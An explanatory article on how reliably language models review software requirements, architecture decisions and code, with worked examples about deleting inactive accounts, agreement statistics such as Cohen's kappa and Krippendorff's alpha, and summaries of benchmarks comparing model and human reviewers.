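# Language models as reviewers of software requirements, architecture and code: reliability and shared blind spots

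## What does a language model reviewer add to rule-based checks?

In software review, someone other than the author examines a piece of software work and reports its defects before other people rely on it. The work may be requirements, architecture or code. A project usually starts from requirements, which state what the software must do. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), a manual from an international association of systems engineers, defines a requirement as an agreed obligation to perform some function or possess some quality. Engineers then design the architecture by dividing the system into parts and deciding which part holds which data and how the parts communicate. Many teams record each decision, with its context and consequences, in a short document called an architecture decision record. Programmers then write the code and submit it as a pull request, a proposed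 set of changes that a colleague reads before it joins the main code.

Requirements, architecture documents and code are all artifacts. An artifact's producer is the person or model that wrote it, and its reviewer is the person or model that examines it and reports defects or gives a verdict. Teams have long used both human reviewers and rule-based checks, which are programs that search an artifact for fixed patterns. More recently, they have started using language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A small feature that deletes inactive accounts illustrates the limits of rule-based checks.

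### The requirement

The first draft of a requirement reads, "The system shall promptly delete inactive accounts." The simplest automatic check for such a sentence is a list of vague words. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, lists "quickly", "easily" and other words ending in "ly" as unverifiable, so a program using that list flags "promptly". The flag is justified because no tester could say whether a deletion that took nine days was prompt. When the author replaces "promptly" with "within 30 days", in line with INCOSE's rule on measurable targets, the program no longer flags the sentence.

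*Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) calls this kind of match a requirements smell, meaning an indicator of a quality problem that may lead to a defect. The program can point to the exact word, but someone else has to judge whether the word does any harm.

The repaired sentence has a worse problem because it doesn't define "inactive," which is on neither list. Google defines an inactive account as one that nobody has used for two years, but it counts an account as active regardless of use if it has money left on a gift card or has bought a book or a film. Google also emails the owner before it deletes anything. If the company's requirement leaves out the gift cards or the warning email, a word list can't detect the omission because it only matches words that are present. To catch the missing gift card exception, a reviewer has to know that the company sells gift cards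 and what customers expect to happen to the balance.

INCOSE defines a correct requirement as one that accurately represents the need or source it came from. Checking correctness therefore means comparing the requirement with that need or source, which a word list can't do because it applies only to the requirement's wording.

In *Which requirements artifact quality defects are automatically detectable?*, Femmer, Unterkalmsteiner and Gorschek (2023) classified 166 of the Swedish Transport Administration's rules for writing requirements. They estimated that a program could check 53% of the rules either perfectly or with a good heuristic, and 25% not at all. Violations were harder to detect the more a rule concerned meaning. These expert estimates predate current language models, and they count rules, not how often people break each one. Of the 42 rules that a program could not check, 34 were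 too unclear to automate, such as "Requirements should contain enough information", which people cannot check either. A language model will still return a verdict on a rule like that, but it is hard to see how the verdict would be useful.

### The architecture decision

The company has separate services for profiles, billing and messages, each with its own database. An architecture decision record proposes one shared nightly job that deletes all data about inactive accounts from the three databases.

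The usual automatic check is a dependency rule. ArchUnit, a free library for Java programs, reads compiled code and can check which packages, classes and layers depend on which. If the team has a rule against importing classes from the billing service and the deletion job imports one, the check fails. But the job in this design imports nothing from billing. It opens a connection to the billing database and sends a delete command with the table's name inside a string, so its imports show no dependency on the billing service.

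The design breaks the rule that each service keeps its data private and other services reach it only through its programming interface (API). Chris Richardson's catalogue of software designs sets out this rule in *Pattern*, its entry on the database per service. The catalogue's entry on shared databases, also titled *Pattern*, describes the problems that come with breaking it. Teams have to coordinate changes to the tables they share, and one service's long transaction can lock a table and block another service. A nightly job that deletes thousands of accounts is likely to involve a long transaction. Billing may also have to keep old invoices for the tax office, and if so, that exception is probably in the billing service's own code.

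The reviewer needs to know which service owns which table, and why. A team that foresees one service connecting to another's tables can write a check for it or set up the database to refuse the connection. But someone has to foresee the problem, and there may be no code yet for a tool to read when the decision record is reviewed.

### The code

In the pull request, the function that picks accounts for deletion subtracts the date of the last sign-in from today's date and selects the account if the difference exceeds two years. A linter, which scans code for suspicious patterns and style violations, reports no problems. A type checker, which verifies that each operation receives the right kind of value, reports none either, because subtracting one date from another is valid.

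But people stay signed in on their phones for years. Under Google's policy, activity includes things a person does while signed in, such as reading an email. Under the company's function, someone who last typed a password three years ago but read their mail this morning would lose the account. The correct field, the date of last activity, may be right next to the one the function uses in the same table. A reviewer has to compare the code with the policy and know something about how people use phones to notice the error.

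Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, is still useful. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) lists security, naming, style, correctness and performance among the things such tools cover. It also cites one study in which insecure code passed two well-known security scanners, and another that found 27 patterns of false warnings in three commercial analysers. The basic limit is that each new type of defect needs its own rule, as *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) notes.

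Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects and ran nine free analysis tools on them with standard settings. Together the tools caught 8. Most of the defects they missed broke conventions particular to the project, such as which layer of the program may use which. A commercial checker reported all 31, some only in part, but Wynter's company makes that checker and had configured it with each project's rules. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing a project's rules more than any limit on what rule-based checks can do.

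*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) gives more direct evidence of the limits of rule-based checks. In a random sample of 50 security vulnerabilities, 40 depended on what the code meant, and 21 of those 40 were hard to express as a rule. One was a difference in response time that mattered only because the code handled sign-ins. The developers of a model-based auditing tool made the count, and they had an interest in the result.

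A language model does not automatically know a project's rules either. Wynter also had three Claude models review and repair the pull requests without help from the checker. On defects that broke architecture rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 5 of 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best of the three, in 19. When the checker supplied the location of each violation and a repair goal, the number of successful runs rose to between 35 and 45.

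Human reviewers miss defects of this kind too. In April 2022 the software company Atlassian ran a script to delete an outdated app from its customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion had supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the app. According to Atlassian (2022), reviewers in the standard peer review focused on which part of the API the script called and how, and nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. A test run could not have exposed the mistake, because the identifiers did not exist in the test environment. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get their products back.

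### What goes into a model reviewer, and what comes out

A model reviewer is a program that assembles a prompt, sends it to a language model and processes the reply. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) reprints a complete prompt that an earlier study used with Llama 2, a model long out of date. The prompt contains a description of the project, the requirement under review, and the name and definition of one quality, such as being unambiguous. The model has to answer yes or no, explain its decision and suggest an improved version of the requirement.

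The main thing a language model adds to rule-based checks is the ability to use an ordinary-language statement of what people intended, such as the project description. The model can compare the requirement with that description. If the description mentions gift cards, the model has at least a chance of connecting them with the deletion of accounts, which a word list cannot do, whatever documents accompany it.

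For code, the input is usually larger and can include the change, the specification behind it and the rest of the repository (the project's full collection of files). In Wynter's experiment, GitHub Copilot's code review had access to the repository, including the maintainers' guides for contributors, and commented on the pull request. Some model reviewers also have tools. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a literature review of model judges in software engineering, describes an experiment on Python solutions in which letting a model judge run code raised its agreement with the correct answers from below 42% to about 72%. For an error like Atlassian's, being able to look up an identifier would matter more than reasoning, because the text of a script may not show whether the identifier belongs to an app or a site.

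He and colleagues also formally define a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item or items to judge and, optionally, a reference, such as a known correct solution. It returns a result, which can be a score, category, ranking or choice, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For the deletion function, the criterion might be correctness and the result "reject", with an explanation that people stay signed in and a suggestion to use the date of last activity. A reviewer that returns a list of findings instead of one verdict also fits the definition.

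In pointwise evaluation, the model judges one item by itself, as a reviewer of a pull request normally does. In pairwise evaluation it picks the better of two items, and in listwise evaluation it ranks several. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes coding systems that mix the first two. In these systems, a model ranks candidate fixes and can then decide whether to accept one for merging or ask for human review. The winner of a comparison can still be wrong. If both versions of the deletion function count from the last sign-in, the better one still deletes the wrong accounts, even if its code is tidier.

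Rule-based checks have a clear advantage in consistency. A linter with fixed settings gives the same answer every time, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that a model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt even when the code stays the same. Some systems therefore divide the work between rules and a model. RUM, a system for reviewing test documents described by He and colleagues, checks syntax and naming with rules and uses the model only for questions such as readability.

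Research on model judges covers code far more than requirements or architecture. A literature search by He and colleagues in August 2025 found 42 studies, 26 of them from that year. They counted 27 studies that judged generated code and five that judged code patches, with some overlap, but only four that dealt with requirements, user stories or system specifications. Their table of artifacts has no row for architecture, and they call for expert evaluations of system designs to fill the gap. They add that current judges work almost entirely on text, so an architecture diagram has to be described in words, which can lose structure that a human expert would see immediately.

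### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer makes a false acceptance when it approves a faulty artifact, and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one or reports a defect that does not exist. Its detection rate is the share of known defects it reports. If 20 of 100 pull requests contain one defect each, a reviewer that finds 15 of the defects, approves the other 5 faulty requests and rejects 8 sound ones has a detection rate of 75%, with 5 false acceptances and 8 false alarms. These measures require a trustworthy answer key. For qualities such as readability, there is often only human opinion, so researchers measure agreement with people instead.

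A detection rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that objected to every line would miss nothing. Wynter's experiment included five pull requests with no planted defect. The models were told to review the change and fix any problems. Working alone on these five, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all 25.

### When the reviewer is also the producer

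The main worry about model review is that a model may be reviewing its own work. Suppose a model wrote the deletion function and took "inactive" to mean "has not signed in". When the same model reviews the function against the requirement, it may well read the word the same way and approve the code. The approval looks like independent confirmation, but it mostly repeats the original misreading. A different model may have the same blind spot if it was trained on similar text. A linter would also miss this defect, but nobody would take a clean linter result as evidence that the meaning of "inactive" had been checked.

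## How is agreement with human reviewers measured?

When there are no known correct answers, as with readability, researchers have people and a model judge the same items and count how often their verdicts match. This count is simple to make, but it is easy to misread.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose 5 of 100 code changes are defective, a human expert rejects exactly those 5, and a model approves all 100. The two agree on 95% of the changes, even though the model missed all five defects.

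Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement the two reviewers would reach by chance given how often each of them approves and rejects, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. In the example, the expert approves 95% of the changes and the model approves 100%, so by chance they would both approve 0.95 × 1.00 = 95% and both reject 0.05 × 0 = 0%. Chance agreement (C) therefore equals observed agreement (A), and kappa is 0. If the model instead rejected 3 of the 5 defective changes and 2 of the 95 sound ones, percent agreement would rise by only one point, to 96%, but kappa would rise from 0 to 0.58.

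This happens with real data too. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a medical study, eight people filled in a checklist from 20 extracts of patient records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.027. Nearly all the answers were the same, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

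According to *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a paper on tumour cells, a kappa of 0.6 or more generally counts as substantial, but the meaning of a value depends on how common positive ratings are. Suppose a model catches 80% of defective changes and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 changes are defective, it agrees with an accurate expert on 85 of them and kappa is 0.70. If only 10 are defective, it agrees on 89, yet kappa falls to 0.53 even though the model's error rates are the same. Kappas from datasets with different shares of defects are therefore hard to compare.

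The formula can also be solved for C, the agreement expected by chance. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models criticise design proposals, reports that two people who marked the same answers agreed on 89.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.75. C is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.58. It is this high mainly because each person answered "not satisfied" about 70% of the time.

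Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ratings on a scale. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / E

D is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and E is the average disagreement expected if the ratings had nothing to do with the items. For ratings from 1 to 5, the researcher picks a distance measure that counts 1 against 5 as a bigger disagreement than 4 against 5.

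Alpha depends on how much the items vary. Suppose two people rate three functions and differ by one point on one of them. If their ratings are 1 and 1, 3 and 4, and 5 and 5, alpha is 0.95 (with squared differences as the distance). If the ratings are 4 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5, alpha is only 0.44, because the functions hardly differ.

Baltes and colleagues report that Krippendorff recommends discarding data with an alpha below 0.667, drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8, and treating data as reliable when alpha is 0.8 or higher.

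### One label from many opinions

Usually several people rate each item. Researchers then merge the ratings into one pooled label, typically the median or the mean, and score the model against it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested what this practice does to the results. (The first author also led the literature review of model judges that the previous section drew on.)

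They reanalysed three datasets from earlier studies. The first contains 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each rated by three people for adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The second contains 400 commit messages (short notes developers attached to their changes), which six volunteers rated for how well they describe what changed and why. The third contains 124 Java snippets that nine computer science students rated for readability. For each dataset, He and colleagues used the scores of the model that had agreed best with people in the original study. These models, all now old, were GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

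| Quality rated | People with each other | Model with the pooled label | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
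| Commit message, what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

*Krippendorff's alpha over all items in each dataset, from He and colleagues (2026).*

The first column of numbers shows how much people disagree. In six of the nine rows, alpha is low enough that Krippendorff would discard the data, and for readability it is 0.23. All six volunteers gave the same "what changed" score to only 8.5% of the commit messages. On 45%, their scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

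Measuring a model against a pooled label can overstate how well it does relative to people. A median smooths out the quirks of individual raters, so it is easier to match than any one person's ratings. On readability, Mistral Large reached 0.28 with the pooled label, while the students reached only 0.23 with each other. This difference doesn't show that the model judges readability better than people do, because only the model was compared with the median.

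To give people the same advantage, He and colleagues held out one rater, compared that person's scores with the median of the others, and repeated this for every rater. The last column shows the result as the matched human baseline. On readability, the model exceeds the agreement between people but falls below this baseline, which is 0.40. The same is true of the reasons given in commit messages, where GPT-4 scores 0.75, compared with 0.69 between people and 0.78 for a held-out person.

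A pooled label can also penalise a model. If three people give a summary 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4, and a model that answers 5 loses credit even though one of the three people gave the same score. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators disagree with the majority label too, so even a person would not get a perfect score, and how close a person would come depends on the task. An agreement score is hard to interpret without the score a person would get on the same task.

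The original models fall below the matched baseline in all nine rows, by 0.03 to 0.30. The gap on readability is not statistically significant, because there are only 124 snippets and the students agreed so little. The baseline is also slightly uneven, because the model is compared with the median of the full panel and the held-out person with the median of one rater fewer. When He and colleagues removed this difference, GPT-4 was still significantly below the baseline on the commit messages with the most human agreement. Mistral Large's shortfall on the snippets with the most agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

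### The items that people dispute

A single alpha for a whole dataset combines items that everyone rates alike with items on which raters disagree. He and colleagues therefore grouped the items by how much the raters agreed and scored the models separately on each group.

On summaries whose adequacy all three people rated the same, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the label was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python, well below the perfect agreement among the people. On summaries that got three different ratings, the model's agreement was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while agreement between people was about zero. One possible reading is that the model matches people's collective judgment better than individual people do, at least in difficult cases.

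A simpler explanation is the way the items were sorted. A summary goes into the disputed group because these same people gave it different scores, so their agreement within that group is bound to be low. The model's score had no influence on the sorting, so it isn't affected in this way.

He and colleagues checked this by scoring one of the three human raters as if that person were the model, using the other two raters to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The held-out rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Because a human rater had the larger lead, the model's lead is not evidence of superhuman judgment.

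For the reasons given in disputed commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between people. The matched baseline raised the human figure to 0.57. Because each message had six raters, a cleaner check could use three to determine which messages were disputed and the other three to provide the labels. This reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03. In a direct comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

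### Newer models and teams of models

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems run on GPT-5.4-mini, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which combine several model judgments into one score. Each of these five judges agreed with the pooled label better than the original model did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.59 on the adequacy of Java summaries, against 0.58 for the much older GPT-4-turbo. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 on conciseness, against 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. The two combined systems scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability, about level with the human baseline. But SE-Jury scored −0.04 on the reasons in commit messages, where GPT-4 had scored 0.75.

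The newer models used the published prompts, which the original researchers had selected because they worked well with older models. Prompts written for the newer models might have helped. Still, it isn't obvious why a model that is better at programming should agree more closely with three annotators on what counts as "concise". A model can interpret the code perfectly and still apply a stricter standard than the annotators, or give middling scores where they give top ones.

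For comparisons that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. A score of 0 corresponds to a random scorer, which ignores the item and draws scores as often as people use them, and a score of 1 corresponds to the agreement between people. For each item, let R, J and H be the average distances from the human ratings of the random scorer, the model and another human rater. The item's weight w is R − H, or 0 if that is negative, and the score is

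HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

On a five-point scale where people use all scores equally often, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and an item rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 drops out because its ratings are further from each other than they would be from a random score. A model that gives a 4 to each of the first two items gets an HCA of 0.60.

By this measure, all three newer models were further from people's ratings than the random scorer was on the conciseness of Java summaries. On readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, above the human reference. But people's ratings of the snippets varied so much that the random scorer and the human reference were close together, so the score is little evidence of who judges readability better.

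### Narrower questions

*SLR-Eval* is much more informative about model judges. The benchmark consists of 58 real design proposals for open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The benchmark's developers used the experts' discussion of each proposal to write yes-or-no criteria for whether a review noticed a particular problem or proposed a particular solution. Models review the original proposals, and other models decide which criteria each review satisfies.

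To check the judging models, two people independently marked 28 reviews, making 852 yes-or-no decisions each. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with three attempts per model. On average, a single model judgment matched a person's on 89.9% of the criteria (kappa 0.74), while the two people matched each other on 89.6% (kappa 0.75). Both figures compare individual judgments, without pooling any labels.

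The majority verdict of all nine model judgments matched the human verdict on 95.8% of the 763 criteria on which the two people agreed. Those criteria are presumably easier, so higher agreement is expected. In all 32 mismatches, both people accepted the answer and the models' majority rejected it. The published percentages imply that both people accepted the answer on about 211 criteria. The majority rejected roughly 15% of these, compared with an overall mismatch rate of 4.2%.

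Why do models do so well here and so poorly on summaries and readability? Disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation. For the adequacy of Java summaries, people agreed with each other at 0.81, which is high, yet GPT-4-turbo and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed below 0.6. (Alpha on a five-point scale and kappa on yes-or-no answers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between people and models is large in one study and close to zero in the other.)

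Judging in *SLR-Eval* is a very different task from rating summaries. The project's experts have already assessed the design, so the judge only has to decide whether a review makes the same point as a criterion, and each criterion is supposed to state which near misses earn no credit. The benchmark's developers also scored draft criteria on how reliably a judge could answer yes or no, and human reviewers later changed or removed 24% of them. Nobody tested or revised the question "Is this summary fluent, from 1 to 5?" in a similar way. The form of the question probably matters more than the use of newer judges in *SLR-Eval*, because moving from GPT-4-turbo to Claude Opus 4.8 barely improved agreement on summaries.

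Two other differences could have helped the models. Language models drafted the criteria before people checked them, so the wording may suit model judges. The human figure also comes from only one pair of markers, who may have been unusually alike or different.

If the form of the question is what matters, a team could get more dependable answers by replacing "Is this requirement good?" with specific questions such as "Does it state what happens to an unused gift card balance?" Someone would still need to know enough to think of those questions.

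### When is a model good enough to replace a person?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to use a model, which an agreement score does not. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The procedure holds out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model's label and the held-out person's label match the labels of the remaining people. It then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, so ties count towards both.

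Since people cost more, Calderon and colleagues subtract a penalty, ε, from the person's share. The model wins against that person if its own share exceeds this reduced share by a statistically significant margin, after correction for multiple tests. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to code review. The best reviewers detect about a third of the known defects in this benchmark. It uses a model to sort review comments into three groups: comments that identify the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. To test Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, two software engineers and a technical director independently sorted 60 comments written by a reviewer based on GPT-5.2. Claude matched the majority of the three experts on 71.7% of the comments. Pairs of experts agreed with each other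 on 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on the pair.

With ε at 0.2 or lower, the model won against none of the three experts. It won against two at 0.3 and all three at 0.5. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the model is a justified substitute for an individual expert when ε, which accounts for the cost of expert time, is at least 0.3.

That conclusion depends heavily on the penalty, ε. At 0.3, the model can win even if its share is almost 30 percentage points lower than the expert's. The model failed at 0.2, the lowest value that Pereira and colleagues consider appropriate for such demanding work. The result therefore supports using the model only if a team would accept a loss of almost 30 points to save its experts' time, not if it wants expert quality. The study also covers only one judge and one reviewer's comments, and other judges can differ greatly. When given the same comments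 by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 classed 95.5% as useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash 36.6%.

The original test cannot be used on many datasets because different people label different items. For each item, *AltRA-Test* instead draws a panel of at least three human labels, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how alpha changes across the dataset. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The model passes if agreement in the mixed panels is reliably no lower than in the human panels, within a margin that by default allows disagreement to grow by 10%. Alpha may therefore fall by 0.02 where the human panels' alpha is 0.8, and by about 0.08 where it is 0.23, as on readability.

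Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the task. When agreement between people is below 0.2, there may be no common opinion for a model to match, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only at or above that level, which the readability ratings barely reach.

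### Opinion and fact

All these methods compare opinions with other opinions. That may be the best anyone can do for readability, since code is readable if people can read it. But a function that deletes the wrong accounts is incorrect even if ten reviewers approve it. Baltes and colleagues warn against the common assumption that people who agree reliably must be right.

Studies score a reviewer against a reference label, which can come from several sources. Ratings collected by researchers record what people think of an item, but they also reflect each rater's taste and inattention. Comments from past reviews were written by experts doing real work, but they cover only what those experts noticed and bothered to write down. If a model finds a real problem that nobody mentioned, a naive comparison counts it as a false alarm. *SLR-Eval* gives such findings neither credit nor penalty, and subtracts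 points only if a finding contradicts what the experts decided, even where they chose badly.

Tests give more direct evidence of whether code is correct because they run it. They can still miss a defect that no test case triggers, and they inherit any mistake in the specification. If the person writing a test also believes that "inactive" means "has not signed in for two years", the faulty deletion function from the previous section passes.

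Bugs that someone later fixed are probably the most convincing labels, because the fix shows that the defect existed and mattered enough to repair. Pereira and colleagues started from 2,294 known bugs and their fixes in open-source Python projects. They kept only the bugs that Claude Opus 4.5 judged a more careful review could have prevented. They then used the version history to trace the repaired lines back to the pull request that had introduced them, and kept a bug only if the lines traced to exactly one pull request. This left 584 bugs.

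These labels can also be incomplete or wrong. A pull request may contain defects that nobody has found yet, so some of a reviewer's correct findings may not count as detections. The filter may have removed bugs that a good human reviewer would have caught. Tracing a faulty line through the history can lead to the wrong change, for example if someone had only reformatted the line.

### Rechecking only the disputes

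Researchers who know that some labels are wrong inflate the model's score if they have an expert recheck only the cases where the model and the label differ.

Suppose 1,000 changes are each labeled "correct" or "defective", and 50 of the labels are wrong. A model gives the wrong verdict on 100 changes, including 40 of the 50 with wrong labels, so its true accuracy is 90%. It disagrees with the label on 70 changes, of which 10 have a wrong label and 60 have a wrong model verdict. An expert rechecks only those 70, without error, and corrects the 10 wrong labels. The model's score rises from 93% to 94%, which is four points above its true accuracy.

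The expert never looked at the 40 changes where the model agreed with a wrong label, so they still count as successes. This kind of recheck can only correct labels that disagreed with the model.

A second model is also wrong on 100 changes but shares only 5 of the label's 50 mistakes, so it scores 90.5% after the same recheck. The two models are equally accurate, but the one that shares more of the label's mistakes scores 3.5 points higher. To avoid this, the expert would also have to recheck a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree, preferably without seeing the model's verdict. The selection effect in the study by He and colleagues has a similar cause, because the ratings that determined which items to examine also went into the score.

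A human reviewer and a model can agree because they make the same mistake. Both can misread a word such as "inactive", and both can be swayed by how an answer is presented. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which human and model judges shifted towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. They also cite evidence that crowdworkers flagged fewer errors in assertive text. Agreement between several models is also weak evidence that they are correct, since they may share a bias.

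Atlassian's deletion script had passed human peer review. If a dataset used such reviews as labels, the script would be labelled correct, and a model that spotted the wrong identifiers would be scored as wrong.

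## What can models judge in software requirements?

Some faults in a requirement, such as a vague word like "promptly", are visible in the sentence itself. Finding others requires comparing the requirement with the rest or knowing the customers. Studies of model reviewers have reached very different conclusions, partly because they tested different kinds of fault.

### The criteria

The international standard ISO 29148 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, *Systems and software engineering*, 2018) covers single requirements and sets of requirements in separate clauses. Its nine characteristics of a single requirement have the same names as INCOSE's. INCOSE lists six more characteristics for sets, including consistency.

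According to *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer can assess six of the nine qualities from the requirement statement itself, but needs information about the project to tell whether a requirement is correct, feasible or necessary. The table refines that division and adds another quality, consistency.

| Criterion | A requirement meets it if | What a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
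| Unambiguous | it has only one interpretation | The sentence |
| Singular | it states exactly one capability | The sentence |
| Verifiable | someone can confirm it by inspection, analysis, demonstration or test | The sentence |
| Conforming | it follows the approved template and style | The sentence and the template |
| Appropriate | its level of detail suits the part of the system it describes | The sentence and an outline of the system |
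| Complete | it contains everything it needs to | Depends on the definition |
| Consistent | it neither conflicts with nor repeats another requirement, and uses words and units the same way | The whole set |
| Necessary | removing it would leave a gap | The whole set and the stakeholders' needs |
| Correct | it accurately represents the need behind it | The stakeholders' needs |
| Feasible | the team can meet it at acceptable cost and risk | Budget, schedule, technology and law |

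*Definitions condensed from INCOSE and Inthongsuk and colleagues.*

The two lists define completeness differently. In the ISO list, as Inthongsuk and colleagues summarise it, a requirement is complete if people can understand it without further explanation. INCOSE also demands enough detail to meet the need behind the requirement. The account deletion requirement is easy to understand without the warning email, but if the company wanted one, the requirement is incomplete by INCOSE's definition. A model and an expert using different definitions can therefore disagree about completeness without either having misread anything.

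Even checking whether a requirement is singular, meaning that it states only one capability, takes some judgment. INCOSE advises against joining words such as "and", "or" and "unless". A word list can find these, but it would also flag "The system shall encrypt names and addresses", which is arguably one capability. The tool that Inthongsuk and colleagues built with GPT-5.4 tends to split requirements too much, which they plan to fix.

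The tool handles missing information sensibly. It sends the model a separate request for each criterion and adds project documents only for correctness, feasibility and necessity. If the user hasn't uploaded any documents, it marks these three as "undetermined" instead of returning a verdict. (Ten practitioners liked the tool's rewritten requirements, but the study did not measure how many defects it finds.)

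### Ten models and 33 hardware requirements

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with experts on two small sets of requirements. The main set has 13 requirements from a NASA contest to design a robotic device that moves a weight around on the International Space Station. The other has 20 requirements for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs, written in 20 minutes by engineering students with no training in systems engineering.

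Three members of the research team, two of them with decades of experience, separately marked each requirement against seven of INCOSE's criteria and then agreed on final labels. They left out feasibility and verifiability because they knew too little about what the organisations involved could do. Each model received the requirements, a description of the project and its intended use, and a short definition of each criterion, but no worked examples. Each model did the whole task 100 times.

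| Model | Released | Median share of problems found, space set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% |
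| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% |

*From Shefa and colleagues.*

In the paper's detailed results, GPT-5 found 47% of the problems, with a false alarm rate of 24%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best Claude model, found 33%, with a false alarm rate of 11%, and in a typical run about half of the problems it reported were on the experts' list. In the paper's abstract, both the 47% and the 11% are attributed to the best Anthropic model, although the 47% is GPT-5's result.

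Two extra boxes on the answer form, "no issues" and "unsure", affect the false alarm rates. The experts left both empty because they had found a definite fault in every requirement, so approving a requirement by ticking "no issues" counted as a false alarm. GPT-4o found no problems and had a 15% false alarm rate, which is exactly what a model would get by approving all 13 requirements. Opus 4.7 rarely ticked either box, so including them lowered its false alarm rate from about 15% to 11%.

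Shefa and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't reliably better. This is true of the GPT models, and GPT-5 also found more of the problems in the students' requirements (61%) than GPT-5.4 (42%) or GPT-5.5 (53%). The Claude models seem to improve more steadily. Their only decline on the space set, from 13% to 10%, was a difference of one problem. On the students' set, though, Opus 4.7 found 35% and the older Sonnet 4.6 found 40%. All ten models are older than the judges in *SLR-Eval*, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

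The same model also gave very different results from run to run. Opus 4.7 found from 13% to 50% of the problems in the space set. Turning down the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, didn't help. At temperature zero, GPT-5.4 still ranged from 20% to 50%. A team that runs such a reviewer once can't tell whether it got a good run.

### Which problems did the models miss?

Shefa and colleagues report results by criterion only for Opus 4.7 on the space set. Their published rates imply that the experts labelled about 30 problems, distributed as follows.

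| Criterion | Problems labelled | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| Correct | 9 | 89% | 0% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Singular | 2 | 50% | 18% |
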